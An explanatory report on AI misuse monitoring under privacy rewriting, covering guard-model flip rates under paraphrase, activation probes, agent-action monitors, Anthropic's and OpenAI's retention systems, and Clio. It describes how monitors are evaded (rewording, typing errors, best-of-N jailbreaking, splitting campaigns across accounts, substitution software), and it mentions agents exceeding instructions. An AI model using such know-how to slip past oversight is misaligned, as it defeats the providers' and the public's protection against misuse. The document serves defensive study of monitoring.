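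The guard models gave every version a safety score from 0 to 1, where a score below 0.5 counts as unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos counted a label flip whenever at least one paraphrase scored on the other side of 0.5 from the original answer. The table shows the percentage of answers with a flip, grouped by the original answer's score.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
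|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

When answers were reworded, the classifiers almost never changed their verdict on those they had confidently rated safe, but they changed it on 36–75% of those they had confidently rated unsafe. A provider using one of these models might block a harmful answer in one wording and let it through in another.

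The unsafe rates are much less certain than they look because they probably come from a few dozen unsafe answers at most for each model. Pinneri and Louizos don't state how many they had, but the smallest counts that would give 35.7% and 53.1% are 5 out of 14 and 17 out of 32. With 5 out of 14, the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 61%. By contrast, a rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 confidently safe answers.

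In such a lopsided sample, some of the low scores were probably false alarms. No human labelled these answers, so a flip shows only that the verdicts were inconsistent. If the original verdict was wrong, the verdict on the paraphrase may be the correct one.

The counting rule also raises the rates. If each paraphrase independently had a 10% chance of flipping the verdict, an answer with ten paraphrases would have at least one flip, and so count as flipped, 65% of the time. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. When Pinneri and Louizos tested their judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met their working standard. A higher confidence threshold raised this to 92%, but the judge then missed more than 90% of the true paraphrases.

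All of these verdicts were on responses. Many guard models receive both the prompt and the response, but are instructed to judge only the response. Privacy software rewrites the prompt, and the provider's model still writes the response in its own words. The flip rates show that guard models can be sensitive to wording, but don't measure how often a private rewrite would hide a harmful prompt.

The six models also date from 2024. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 and 4 trailed the strongest guard models on datasets that mix harmful and harmless text. They did better on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, classifying 95% and 93% of them correctly, compared with 77% for WildGuard, another guard model.

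### Training for consistent verdicts

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to score all paraphrases of an answer alike. The method doesn't need human labels:

1. The guard model scores every paraphrase of an answer. The software uses the spread of these scores to choose which sets of paraphrases to train on.
2. It converts the scores to log-odds, which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and checks whether the set has a long tail on one side.
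3. It picks one target score for the set. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is close to the less safe majority. If a few look much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th.
4. It adjusts a small number of added parameters to bring every paraphrase's score closer to the target.

Suppose five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90, where higher means safer. The upper scores form a long tail, so the training target is 0.15 rather than the mean of 0.39. Training then pushes the two paraphrases that had passed as safe towards an unsafe verdict. Consistency alone does not ensure accuracy, since a model that calls everything safe is perfectly consistent. When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean or the median as the target, scores drifted upwards and accuracy fell slightly.

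The paper reports that training cut the average flip rate by about 58%. But this average gives equal weight to the three score bands, so it can fall when answers merely move from one band to another. Temperature scaling, another technique in the paper, pulls every score towards 0.5 without letting any cross it, so it can't change any verdict. Yet it lowered the average flip rate from 36% to 21%.

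A simple split at 0.5 avoids this problem. The next table gives flip rates for all answers that a model originally scored as unsafe, and accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels. All figures are percentages.

| Guard model | Unsafe verdicts that flip, before and after training | Accuracy, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59.1 → 50.0 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
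| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79.5 → 36.8 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 79.7 → 65.4 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67.4 → 46.8 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59.4 → 35.7 | 47.7 → 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 63.6 → 33.8 | 48.0 → 49.1 |

By this measure, the average flip rate fell from 68% to 45%. Flips among answers scored as safe became slightly more common in five of the six models but stayed below 4%. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, so the models didn't become more consistent just by becoming more lenient.

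### From paraphrases to privacy noise

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested how chat models answered five paraphrases of each dual-use request, one that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. On average, all five answers were safe for only 53% of the requests. The other requests drew at least one unsafe answer, and some may have drawn five. The models were answering the requests, not monitoring them, but the result suggests that small changes in wording matter most for ambiguous requests, which are also the first that metric LDP hides.

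Private rewriting usually changes a text more than these paraphrases do. *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (2026) found that even when rewriting preserves the topic, it often makes personal or persuasive writing read more like a factual report. A request for a scam message might then lose the urgency and pressure that would have helped a monitor recognise it.

In a harder test, Pinneri and Louizos had the answers rewritten in four styles absent from the training data, including legal jargon and pirate talk. Before training, the models changed their rating to unsafe for 6–49% of the answers they had confidently rated safe, compared with less than 1% for ordinary paraphrases. Training reduced this share in three models and increased it in the other three. If privacy software makes prompts equally unusual, innocent users may face many more false alarms.

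Training guard models on rewritten text is a plausible remedy, since retraining had already recovered part of the loss for a sentiment classifier. But the consistency method would have to change, because it assumes that every version means the same thing. Suppose a provider makes ten noisy rewrites of a harmful request, and seven lose the harmful part and score as safe. The low scores of the other three then form the tail, so the target becomes a safe score. Training would then push the guard model to rate those three versions as safe, even though they are still recognisably harmful.

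A provider could avoid this by rewriting prompts it had already labelled and training the guard model on the rewrites with their original labels. The guard model could then learn which signs of misuse tend to survive rewriting, but it still couldn't recover a distinction that the noise had removed.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Some monitors take a language model's activations as input instead of the prompt's text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model uses to represent each token, and it recalculates them at each layer. A small classifier that takes these numbers as input is called an activation probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes probes for cyberattack requests and reports that its findings informed probes now running in Gemini. The probes add very little computation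 because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

A recent example is Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano, Stein and colleagues built for the company's 501-billion-parameter Beam model (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). The probe has only about 350,000 parameters. It combines the activations from one of Beam's layers at every token with a running summary of the conversation to produce a harm score. With an extra graphics processor, the probe reduced Beam's output speed by only 0.6% at 64 simultaneous users.

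The researchers trained the probe on about a million labelled chunks of conversation, each a single request, action or explanation. They tested it on 6,282 new conversations, many of them long sessions in which the model used software tools. For comparison, they gave Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, the text of each conversation and a misuse policy. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 1% or 5% of the harmless conversations in a separate validation set.

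| What the monitor had to find | Threshold setting | Iris: harmful flagged | Iris: harmless flagged | Kimi K3: harmful flagged | Kimi K3: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks | 5% | 93.1% | 10.8% | 72.7% | 7.2% |
| Conversations with any harmful chunk | 5% | 94.1% | 5.4% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| Conversations with any harmful chunk | 1% | 80.2% | 1.0% | 64.9% | 1.2% |
| Isolated harmful requests | 5% | 78.7% | 5.7% | 75.5% | 2.9% |
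| Isolated harmful requests | 1% | 67.6% | 2.0% | 57.6% | 0.1% |

The headline result of 93.1% against 72.7% is for locating the harm within a conversation. When the monitors only had to flag the conversation as a whole, the gap at the same setting was 1.5 percentage points. The gap was much larger at the stricter setting, which is closer to what a provider with millions of users needs.

The last two rows come from an outside collection of single requests, the closest of these tests to a one-off rewritten prompt. Iris caught more of the harmful requests but also flagged more harmless ones. When Alfano and colleagues compared the monitors at equally low false-positive rates, Kimi K3 and two other text monitors did better than the probe.

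Iris also had an advantage in the main test because the same process labelled its training data and the test data. The text monitors received the policy but were not trained on those labels.

### Why a probe might tolerate rewording

If Beam can interpret a garbled prompt, its activations should reflect at least some of the prompt's meaning. A probe on those activations can use Beam's interpretation, whereas a separate text classifier has to interpret the garbled words itself. Using a probe could therefore close the gap in ability between a provider's main model and a cheaper monitor.

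A probe can also keep monitoring while the model writes its answer. In the Iris test, 70% of the harmful chunks were the model's own reasoning, actions or responses. The user's privacy software does not rewrite these before the provider sees them.

Two of the Iris results suggest that the probe tolerates some changes in wording. When tested on adversarial requests, a probe trained only on direct requests scored 0.910 and one trained on adversarial requests scored 0.917, where 0.5 is chance. Alfano and colleagues also replayed 1,282 attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 93% of them by the end of the answer, most of them before the answer began.

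But those requests were still clear enough for Beam to carry out, and nobody had added privacy noise to them. The probe also relied heavily on training data that resembled the test data. A version trained only on artificial conversations scored 0.70 on real deployment traffic and purchased test data, while one whose training included such material scored 0.84. Rewritten prompts could differ even more from the training data, so the probe has to be tested on them directly.

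In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The probes were at least 98% accurate on prompts similar to their training data, but they caught at most 43% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar collections, and sometimes none. The researchers then replaced the harmful content with something innocent and kept the sentence structure. The probes still labelled 63–92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. Paraphrasing the harmless prompts removed most of the false alarms, which shows that the probes' labels had depended largely on the form of the sentence.

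Probes do seem to detect more than vocabulary, however. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes on a collection in which harmful and harmless prompts share the same alarming words. The probes beat a classifier based only on the text by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. On a second collection, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

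Paraphrasing hurt detection far more in a study of a different task. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) used probes to detect dishonesty in small models that had learned to give wrong answers. The probes' AUC fell from almost 1 on the original questions to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased ones, barely better than guessing.

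### What typing errors do to a probe

The closest experiment to character-level privacy noise tested ordinary typing errors. In *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), researchers at the security company Zenity trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the user's message. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe detected 97.4% of malicious prompts, but 85.4% after the researchers made an average of 3.3 small changes to each message. The changes usually did not alter how the model interpreted the request.

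The disturbance was strongest at the mistyped token and had mostly faded about ten tokens later. David and colleagues tested three defences based on training or on where the probe takes its reading:

| Defence | Malicious prompts caught after typing errors | Loss compared with clean text, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| Training on text with errors | 93.8% | 3.7 |
| Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activations there | 98.7% | 0.6 |
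| Combining readings from the whole message | not given | 0.3–0.5 |

The user cannot see the added text, and the software removes it before the model answers. The last row covers three probe designs that read every token.

These defences are suited to messages with a few errors near the end. When the researchers put an error in every second word, the two best designs lost almost four percentage points, and one that averaged the whole message lost 17. Character-level privacy introduces even more errors, changing more than a quarter of all characters at ε = 5.5.

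Unfamiliar text was a bigger problem than typing errors. When David and colleagues tested the original probe on datasets it hadn't seen in training, it caught only 39% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, even when the text had no typing errors. Reading from the added text raised this to 47%.

A provider could also send uncertain cases to a stronger monitor. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low, and sent the rest, about 8% of cases, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone. If rewriting pushed more prompts into the middle range of scores, the provider would have to use the larger model more often and could lose much of the saving from using the probe first.

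### Judging the agent's actions

Researchers have mostly tested misuse monitors on different data with different measures, so the results are hard to compare. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests 17 monitor configurations on the same set of about 6,200 simulated conversations with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In some conversations, the user pursues a harmful goal over several requests. In others, the agent reads a malicious instruction in material such as an email.

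The monitors were compared on how many harmful conversations each caught while flagging no more than 10% of harmless ones. A monitor's first flag counted as in time if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the step that completes the harmful goal.

The monitor's instructions made a large difference. When a monitor read the whole conversation and judged the intent of the tasks, its AUC was 0.96 for detecting harmful users but 0.52 for detecting malicious instructions in outside material. When the same model judged the agent's latest action instead, its AUCs were 0.95 and 0.99. This second monitor caught 94% of the conversations with harmful users, but its first flag came at the right time in only 43%. The best timing result was 50%, and most mistimed flags were too early. On most models, monitors of this kind also flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the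 agent refused as soon as the harm became apparent.

Monitoring an agent's actions could work when prompts are rewritten, because the agent's commands come from the provider's model, not the user's software. If the user's wording is garbled but the agent starts copying passwords, the commands are still visible to the monitor. But pseudonyms would still hide whose passwords they were, and an agent that misunderstood a rewritten request might do something the user never wanted.

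The benchmark covers only monitors that read text, and none of its conversations have gone through privacy software. To extend it, researchers could rewrite the users' messages with such software and run the agents again. They would have to label the new conversations, since an agent might act differently after the rewrite. They would also have to keep each monitor's threshold fixed to see whether false alarms rise. They could run activation probes on the same conversations if they had access to the agent model's activations.

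## Keeping prompts for misuse checks: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

A monitor can track a user's goal across several requests only if it has a record of the earlier ones. Many businesses have contracts that prevent this by requiring the provider to delete each prompt after answering it. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped accepting these terms for its most capable models. OpenAI kept them, and by September both companies had announced systems that monitor prompts over time while the customer controls the stored text.

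### What zero data retention covers

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets the cut-off at when the response is returned to the customer. Real-time classifiers can still check a request and block it before then.

The arrangement has exceptions. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years, even for a customer with ZDR. Some features also need storage, so prompts submitted in batches stay on Anthropic's servers for 29 days, and uploaded files stay until they expire or someone deletes them. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also covers logs, metadata, telemetry and safety signals.

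Suspected child sexual abuse material is another exception. US law requires providers to report it, so OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even when the customer has ZDR. AWS may also block, store and review such images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Software that rewrites only text wouldn't interfere with this check because it leaves images unchanged.

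Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers zero data retention (ZDR) on its consumer plans. For a consumer like Kaiser Soze, who asks a chatbot about his own retirement, rewriting the prompt is one of the few ways to keep his details out of the provider's records.

### Thirty days for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began to require that prompts and responses for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 be kept for 30 days. The rule applied on every platform that offers these models, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Both share the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity and biology. Only approved partners can use Mythos.

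A company with ZDR could turn on retention for a single workspace and use Fable there. Its other workspaces kept ZDR but had no access to the new model.

Anthropic's current policy, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, gives best-of-N jailbreaking as one reason for the rule. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. If each version has a 1% chance of getting through, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will. A classifier that keeps no record of earlier requests treats the 300th attempt like the first. Anthropic also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, where the pattern may appear only across many requests.

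Automated systems scan the text Anthropic retains. By default, no Anthropic employee can read it, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that the systems have flagged. A tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless the systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

When customers use Fable through Amazon Bedrock, AWS stores the text and doesn't share it with Anthropic, and AWS staff may review flagged traffic. An operator who split a campaign between Anthropic and Bedrock accounts would therefore leave each company with only some of the prompts to compare.

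For most of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, and eligible customers can ask it to keep none. Keeping only flagged traffic means storing much less text, but it can miss misuse spread across requests that each look harmless, because AWS would have kept none of them.

Anthropic expected to lose business over the rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. Anthropic still called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests.

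According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps private, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR for more capable models. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what the system should catch. A user asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from an ordinary researcher, but together they may point to an attack.

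ZDR customers' prompts and responses stay on infrastructure that the customers control. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. In both cases, automated systems look for patterns across related requests. When they find one, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity.

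OpenAI can use this signal to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff can't open the conversation to check whether the alert was right. The customer investigates using its own records, and can send OpenAI the relevant text to appeal or to explain legitimate work.

OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. A limited search of the web and news found neither the paper nor an announcement that the rollout had begun, though OpenAI may have shared them privately with customers. Early testers at the time of the preview included Microsoft and the data company Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

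### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's preview, news appeared that Anthropic would also let customers hold the stored text. Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1, after consulting more than 100 customers, including large US banks.

According to Anthropic, customers generally understood the security value of retention, but many in regulated industries couldn't easily accept a new company holding their data because they would have had to notify their own customers and update contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They were willing to have alerts reviewed by a person if the reviewer was one of their own trained and cleared employees.

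EFS therefore stores the prompts and responses in the customer's own cloud account, where the customer controls the encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen credentials. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and transfer the data.

The system entered public beta on November 23 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). When the monitor finds a possible threat, it creates a Safety Case, and the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*), so the team has to find the transcripts in its own storage.

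The cloud company, rather than Anthropic, runs the monitor on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments. Microsoft's equivalent service, Foundry, didn't yet support EFS when the beta opened.

The table compares the two systems with Anthropic's standard rule.

| | Standard 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI in a planned version |
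| Who controls the encryption keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What software reads the stored text | Automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud company | Automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI's automated systems |
| What the provider's staff can learn from a flag | The flagged conversation | What the customer reports back | The alert's category and severity |
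| Who reviews a flag | Approved staff at Anthropic or AWS | The customer's security team | The customer |

The EFS column applies to customers who have turned on all the controls. In September, Anthropic described customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review as separate options.

Popular AI (2026) objects in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that this gives customers custody of the logs, not zero retention. A mandatory copy still exists, which matters to a law firm that doesn't want any lasting record of a client's question. The same objection applies to Private Safety Processing, because the text has to be stored somewhere for software to read it later. OpenAI can still truthfully say that it doesn't retain the text.

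### The rules for the 5.2 models

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 and applied the 30-day rule to both. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception that lets eligible customers use Fable 5.2, 5.1 and 5 with ZDR for their internal business applications until they move to EFS. Real-time classifiers still check this traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception, including in response to misuse.

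On Bedrock, AWS gives eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 only through December 31, 2026. After that, it will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days. EFS should let them choose their own storage and keys for the retained text.

Until they move to EFS, these customers can use some of Anthropic's most capable models without the stored history that Anthropic called essential in August. Anthropic may consider them low-risk because they are established companies using the models internally. But it also cites stolen enterprise credentials as a reason for retention, and that risk applies to established companies too. The exception suggests that Anthropic was willing to accept some loss of detection, at least for a few months, to keep these customers.

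### How much does a monitor need to remember?

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that some misuse can be detected only by looking across requests. In the Chinese news report *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (CBINEWS, 2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the provider to keep the alert. He adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

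How much a provider has to store depends on the attack. To catch a best-of-N attack, it might only need to count how often a classifier blocks each account's requests. In Houze's example, that count would stay at zero because no single question would trigger a block. A monitor could instead store a short label for each request, such as "software weakness" or "avoiding security tools", and look for suspicious combinations. This would work only if someone had chosen the right labels in advance.

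The full text lets analysts search past conversations for a pattern they discover later, and helps them rule out false alarms. A burglar and a locksmith might have the same labels, but analysts could probably tell them apart by reading their conversations.

Stolen credentials are harder to detect from one request. A thief using a bank's access key might ask ordinary programming questions, but at unusual hours or about systems that the bank doesn't own. The monitor has to compare these requests with the account's normal activity. Request times and volumes would reveal some differences without any text, but not which systems the thief was asking about.

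Pogorelec cites as an example an operation against roughly 50 organisations, documented in Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The operation shows that attackers spread work across sessions, but not that 30 days of text was necessary to catch them. When announcing their systems, neither company gave figures for how many attacks missed by single-request classifiers are caught by a monitor with a history.

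Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without explaining why 30 days is the right length. Anthropic didn't state how long EFS's rolling window is. If it were 30 days, an attacker could carry out four steps 11 days apart, and the window would never contain all four. A longer window would catch this attack but would also expose more text if someone broke into the storage.

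### Checking what the automated systems do

Both companies emphasise that their employees don't read the stored text. In its article, DeepLearning.AI objects that this doesn't mean the companies' systems can't read it. The monitor has to decrypt the text to look for misuse, so the customer must give the software access even if no employee ever has the key.

Automated reading reduces some risks. A curious employee can't browse through a bank's conversations, and the monitor may send the provider only a few words. If it had 20 categories and five levels of severity, there would be only 100 possible alerts. But the choice of categories matters as much as their number. An alert for "attempted cyberattack" would reveal little about an innocent customer, while an alert for "discussion of a merger" could reveal a valuable secret.

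When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or disclosed the criteria its software would use to identify a cyberattack. Gogia also thinks the system is easier to build than to verify, because security companies have long detected threats from derived signals instead of raw content.

One way to check the software is to combine confidential computing with remote attestation. Sai Deep Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the abstract of a talk, proposes these among other methods for giving customers stronger guarantees than a written policy can. Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, but the abstract doesn't mention Private Safety Processing. A typical arrangement would work like this:

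1. The monitor runs in protected memory that the server's operator can't read.
2. The processor produces a signed fingerprint of the software running there.
3. The customer compares this fingerprint with that of a version that independent auditors have examined.
4. If they match, the customer releases the decryption key to the protected memory, and only the alert can leave.

The customer then has evidence of which program runs on its prompts. The customer still has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the auditors, and a correct fingerprint doesn't show that the program classifies prompts accurately.

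Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Updates are especially difficult for misuse detection because a provider may want to respond to a new attack within hours. Each update changes the fingerprint, so the customer must either wait for auditors to examine the new version or accept it unexamined.

A court could also order a company to hand over the stored text. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. DeepLearning.AI asked in an article whether someone suing the provider could obtain logs kept in a customer's own storage. Neither company had addressed that question.

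Keeping the text with the customer also gives the customer more work. A bank that reviews its own alerts needs trained staff, and Gogia argues that ZDR shifts the burden of investigation without removing it. The provider also has to rely on the customer's honesty, which is reasonable when the suspect is an employee, an outside thief or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. But if the company itself is running the fraud, its security team could dismiss the alert.

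OpenAI has some protection against this because it receives the category and severity directly. With EFS, Anthropic relies more on what the customer reports, although its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply. Limiting both systems to eligible customers also helps, since a new account with a stolen payment card is unlikely to qualify.

### Limiting storage or limiting what the provider reads

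With ZDR, the provider reads the original prompt and then deletes it, while with local rewriting the provider reads only the rewritten prompt but may keep it for years.

If Soze's employer has ZDR and sends his retirement question unchanged, the provider's model receives his name, age and salary, and the provider's classifiers can check them. A hacker who later breaks into the provider's storage shouldn't find these details unless one of the exceptions applied. If his employer instead uses Prεεmpt without ZDR, the provider never receives his name or exact figures. The hacker might find his question with a false name, a noisy age and a noisy salary.

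With ZDR, the employer has to trust the provider to delete the prompt, because it can't directly observe the deletion. With Prεεmpt, it can inspect the rewritten prompt before sending it. But ZDR covers the whole prompt, including descriptions that identify someone without naming them, which Prεεmpt would leave unchanged.

ZDR removes the history, but a misuse monitor can still read each request in full, so ZDR has little effect on a classifier that detects openly harmful prompts. Rewriting can leave the history intact, but it degrades the text of each request, and strong word-level noise might hide the harm from the classifier. If a customer uses both, the monitor loses the original wording and the history, unless EFS or Private Safety Processing restores some of the history.

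### What EFS and Private Safety Processing would read after rewriting

Neither company's announcement covers customers who rewrite their prompts before sending them, so the likely effects have to be inferred from the published designs. Both systems monitor the traffic between the customer and the model. If the customer's software has already changed a prompt, the monitor will receive the rewritten version, even if the stored copy is in the customer's own cloud account.

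With pseudonymisation, the monitor should still detect most harmful requests and link some of them. If an agent uses the same stolen password in two sessions, software that encrypts passwords with a fixed key, as Prεεmpt does with names and account numbers, would send the monitor the same false password both times. LLM-Redactor's temporary markers would hide the connection.

Randomising words or whole sentences would do more damage. In Houze's example, the monitor has to recognise two ambiguous questions and connect them, and the noise could obscure either one. Linking a month of prompts would provide more evidence, but it would also reduce the user's privacy.

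Randomised rewriting could also cause false alarms. If an honest employee sends the same question ten times because the answers are poor, the software will produce ten slightly different prompts, which a monitor for best-of-N jailbreaking might flag as an attack. If the provider ignored such variation, a real attacker could use the same software to avoid detection.

The customer's reviewers, however, may have the encryption key or the original prompt, which would give them an advantage over the provider's reviewers. Suppose EFS flags a request to write a message asking "Jane Morris" to move her savings. The bank's security team can use the Prεεmpt key to find out that the message was meant for Anna Keller and warn her, without Anthropic's staff needing to learn her name.

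For this to work, the bank has to keep a copy of each employee's key. The key can't undo random noise, so if noise had changed any figures or words, the bank would also have to store the original prompt and link it to the provider's request ID. It would then have two copies of a sensitive conversation to protect. Its reviewers would still see only the conversations that the monitor had flagged based on the rewritten text.

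### A monitor inside the customer's boundary

The customer could instead check the original prompt before rewriting it. A bank, for example, could route every employee's request through its own server, which would run a guard model, apply the privacy software and forward the result. The server would be inside what Ganesh and colleagues call the trusted environment, so the guard model could read real names and numbers without sending them to the provider.

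Anthropic already advises developers to run a moderation service on their users' prompts before sending them to Claude, though it doesn't discuss rewriting. If another company hosts that service, it would receive the original prompts, so a developer who wants to keep them private would have to run the guard model on its own machines.

A monitor at the bank might catch misuse that the provider would miss even with the unaltered prompt. Suppose an employee asks for a polite message inviting Anna Keller to call a phone number about her account. The bank can check its own records, which the provider doesn't have, to see whether the number belongs to one of its branches and whether the employee normally handles her account.

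The monitor would miss a thief who steals the bank's access key and contacts the provider directly, since that traffic never passes through the bank's server. The provider might still notice it, because prompts from this account would suddenly contain real names instead of the usual substitutes. The thief could avoid this by using similar substitution software, so the bank should also restrict where its key works.

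The provider also cannot easily confirm that the bank checked the right prompt. With format-preserving encryption, an auditor with the key can encrypt the original names again and see whether the results match the substitutes the provider received.

Random rewriting doesn't allow such a simple check. Under LDP over whole prompts, any original could have produced the rewritten text. A dishonest user could show the auditor a harmless prompt and random numbers that turn it into the text the provider received. If the auditor reran the software with them, the output would match that text exactly.

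The bank's server can prevent an employee from doing this by choosing the random numbers itself and recording the original before rewriting it. The provider would still have to trust the server. If the guard model and the privacy software ran together in protected memory, remote attestation could let the provider confirm that the approved programs had processed each prompt. The guard model would read the original, and the provider would receive only the rewritten prompt and perhaps a safety label.

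For individual users, the monitor would have to run on their own devices. A phone could check Soze's question before adding noise to his salary, but a fraudster could switch the check off. The provider could accept prompts only from attested software, but that would exclude many ordinary devices and programs. Even then, someone could word a harmful request so that the local monitor didn't recognise it.

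Even a reliable monitor inside one company covers only that company's traffic. If a criminal group uses stolen keys from 40 businesses, each business may see just a few unremarkable requests. To find the campaign, the businesses would have to share some information about those requests, perhaps only counts or summaries. The same problem arises with EFS if each customer's text stays in separate storage. Anthropic wants to detect misuse across accounts, but it didn't explain in its announcement whether its software can compare accounts belonging to different customers.

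## Learning about misuse from summaries: Clio and the attack on it

A provider can also add privacy after receiving the original text, by having software read every prompt in full while analysts see only descriptions of large groups of conversations. Anthropic built a system called Clio to do this. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio* how the system works and how the company has used it to find misuse.

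### From conversations to labelled groups

Clio processes a sample of conversations in four steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software converts the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones together. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
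3. A model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. It also arranges the groups under broader headings.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

Clio might summarize Kaiser Soze's question as "plan retirement savings" and group it with thousands of similar requests. An analyst would see the group's size and description, but not his name or salary.

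Clio recovered the right category for 94% of 19,476 artificial chats with known topics. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, Anthropic's tests detected no private information in the final descriptions. But Clio's privacy protections depend on the models following their instructions, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to give a formal guarantee for such detailed descriptions.

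### Finding coordinated misuse

Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them to produce spam, and removed them. Clio also found a network of accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares meanings, it grouped some requests that a search for matching text would have missed.

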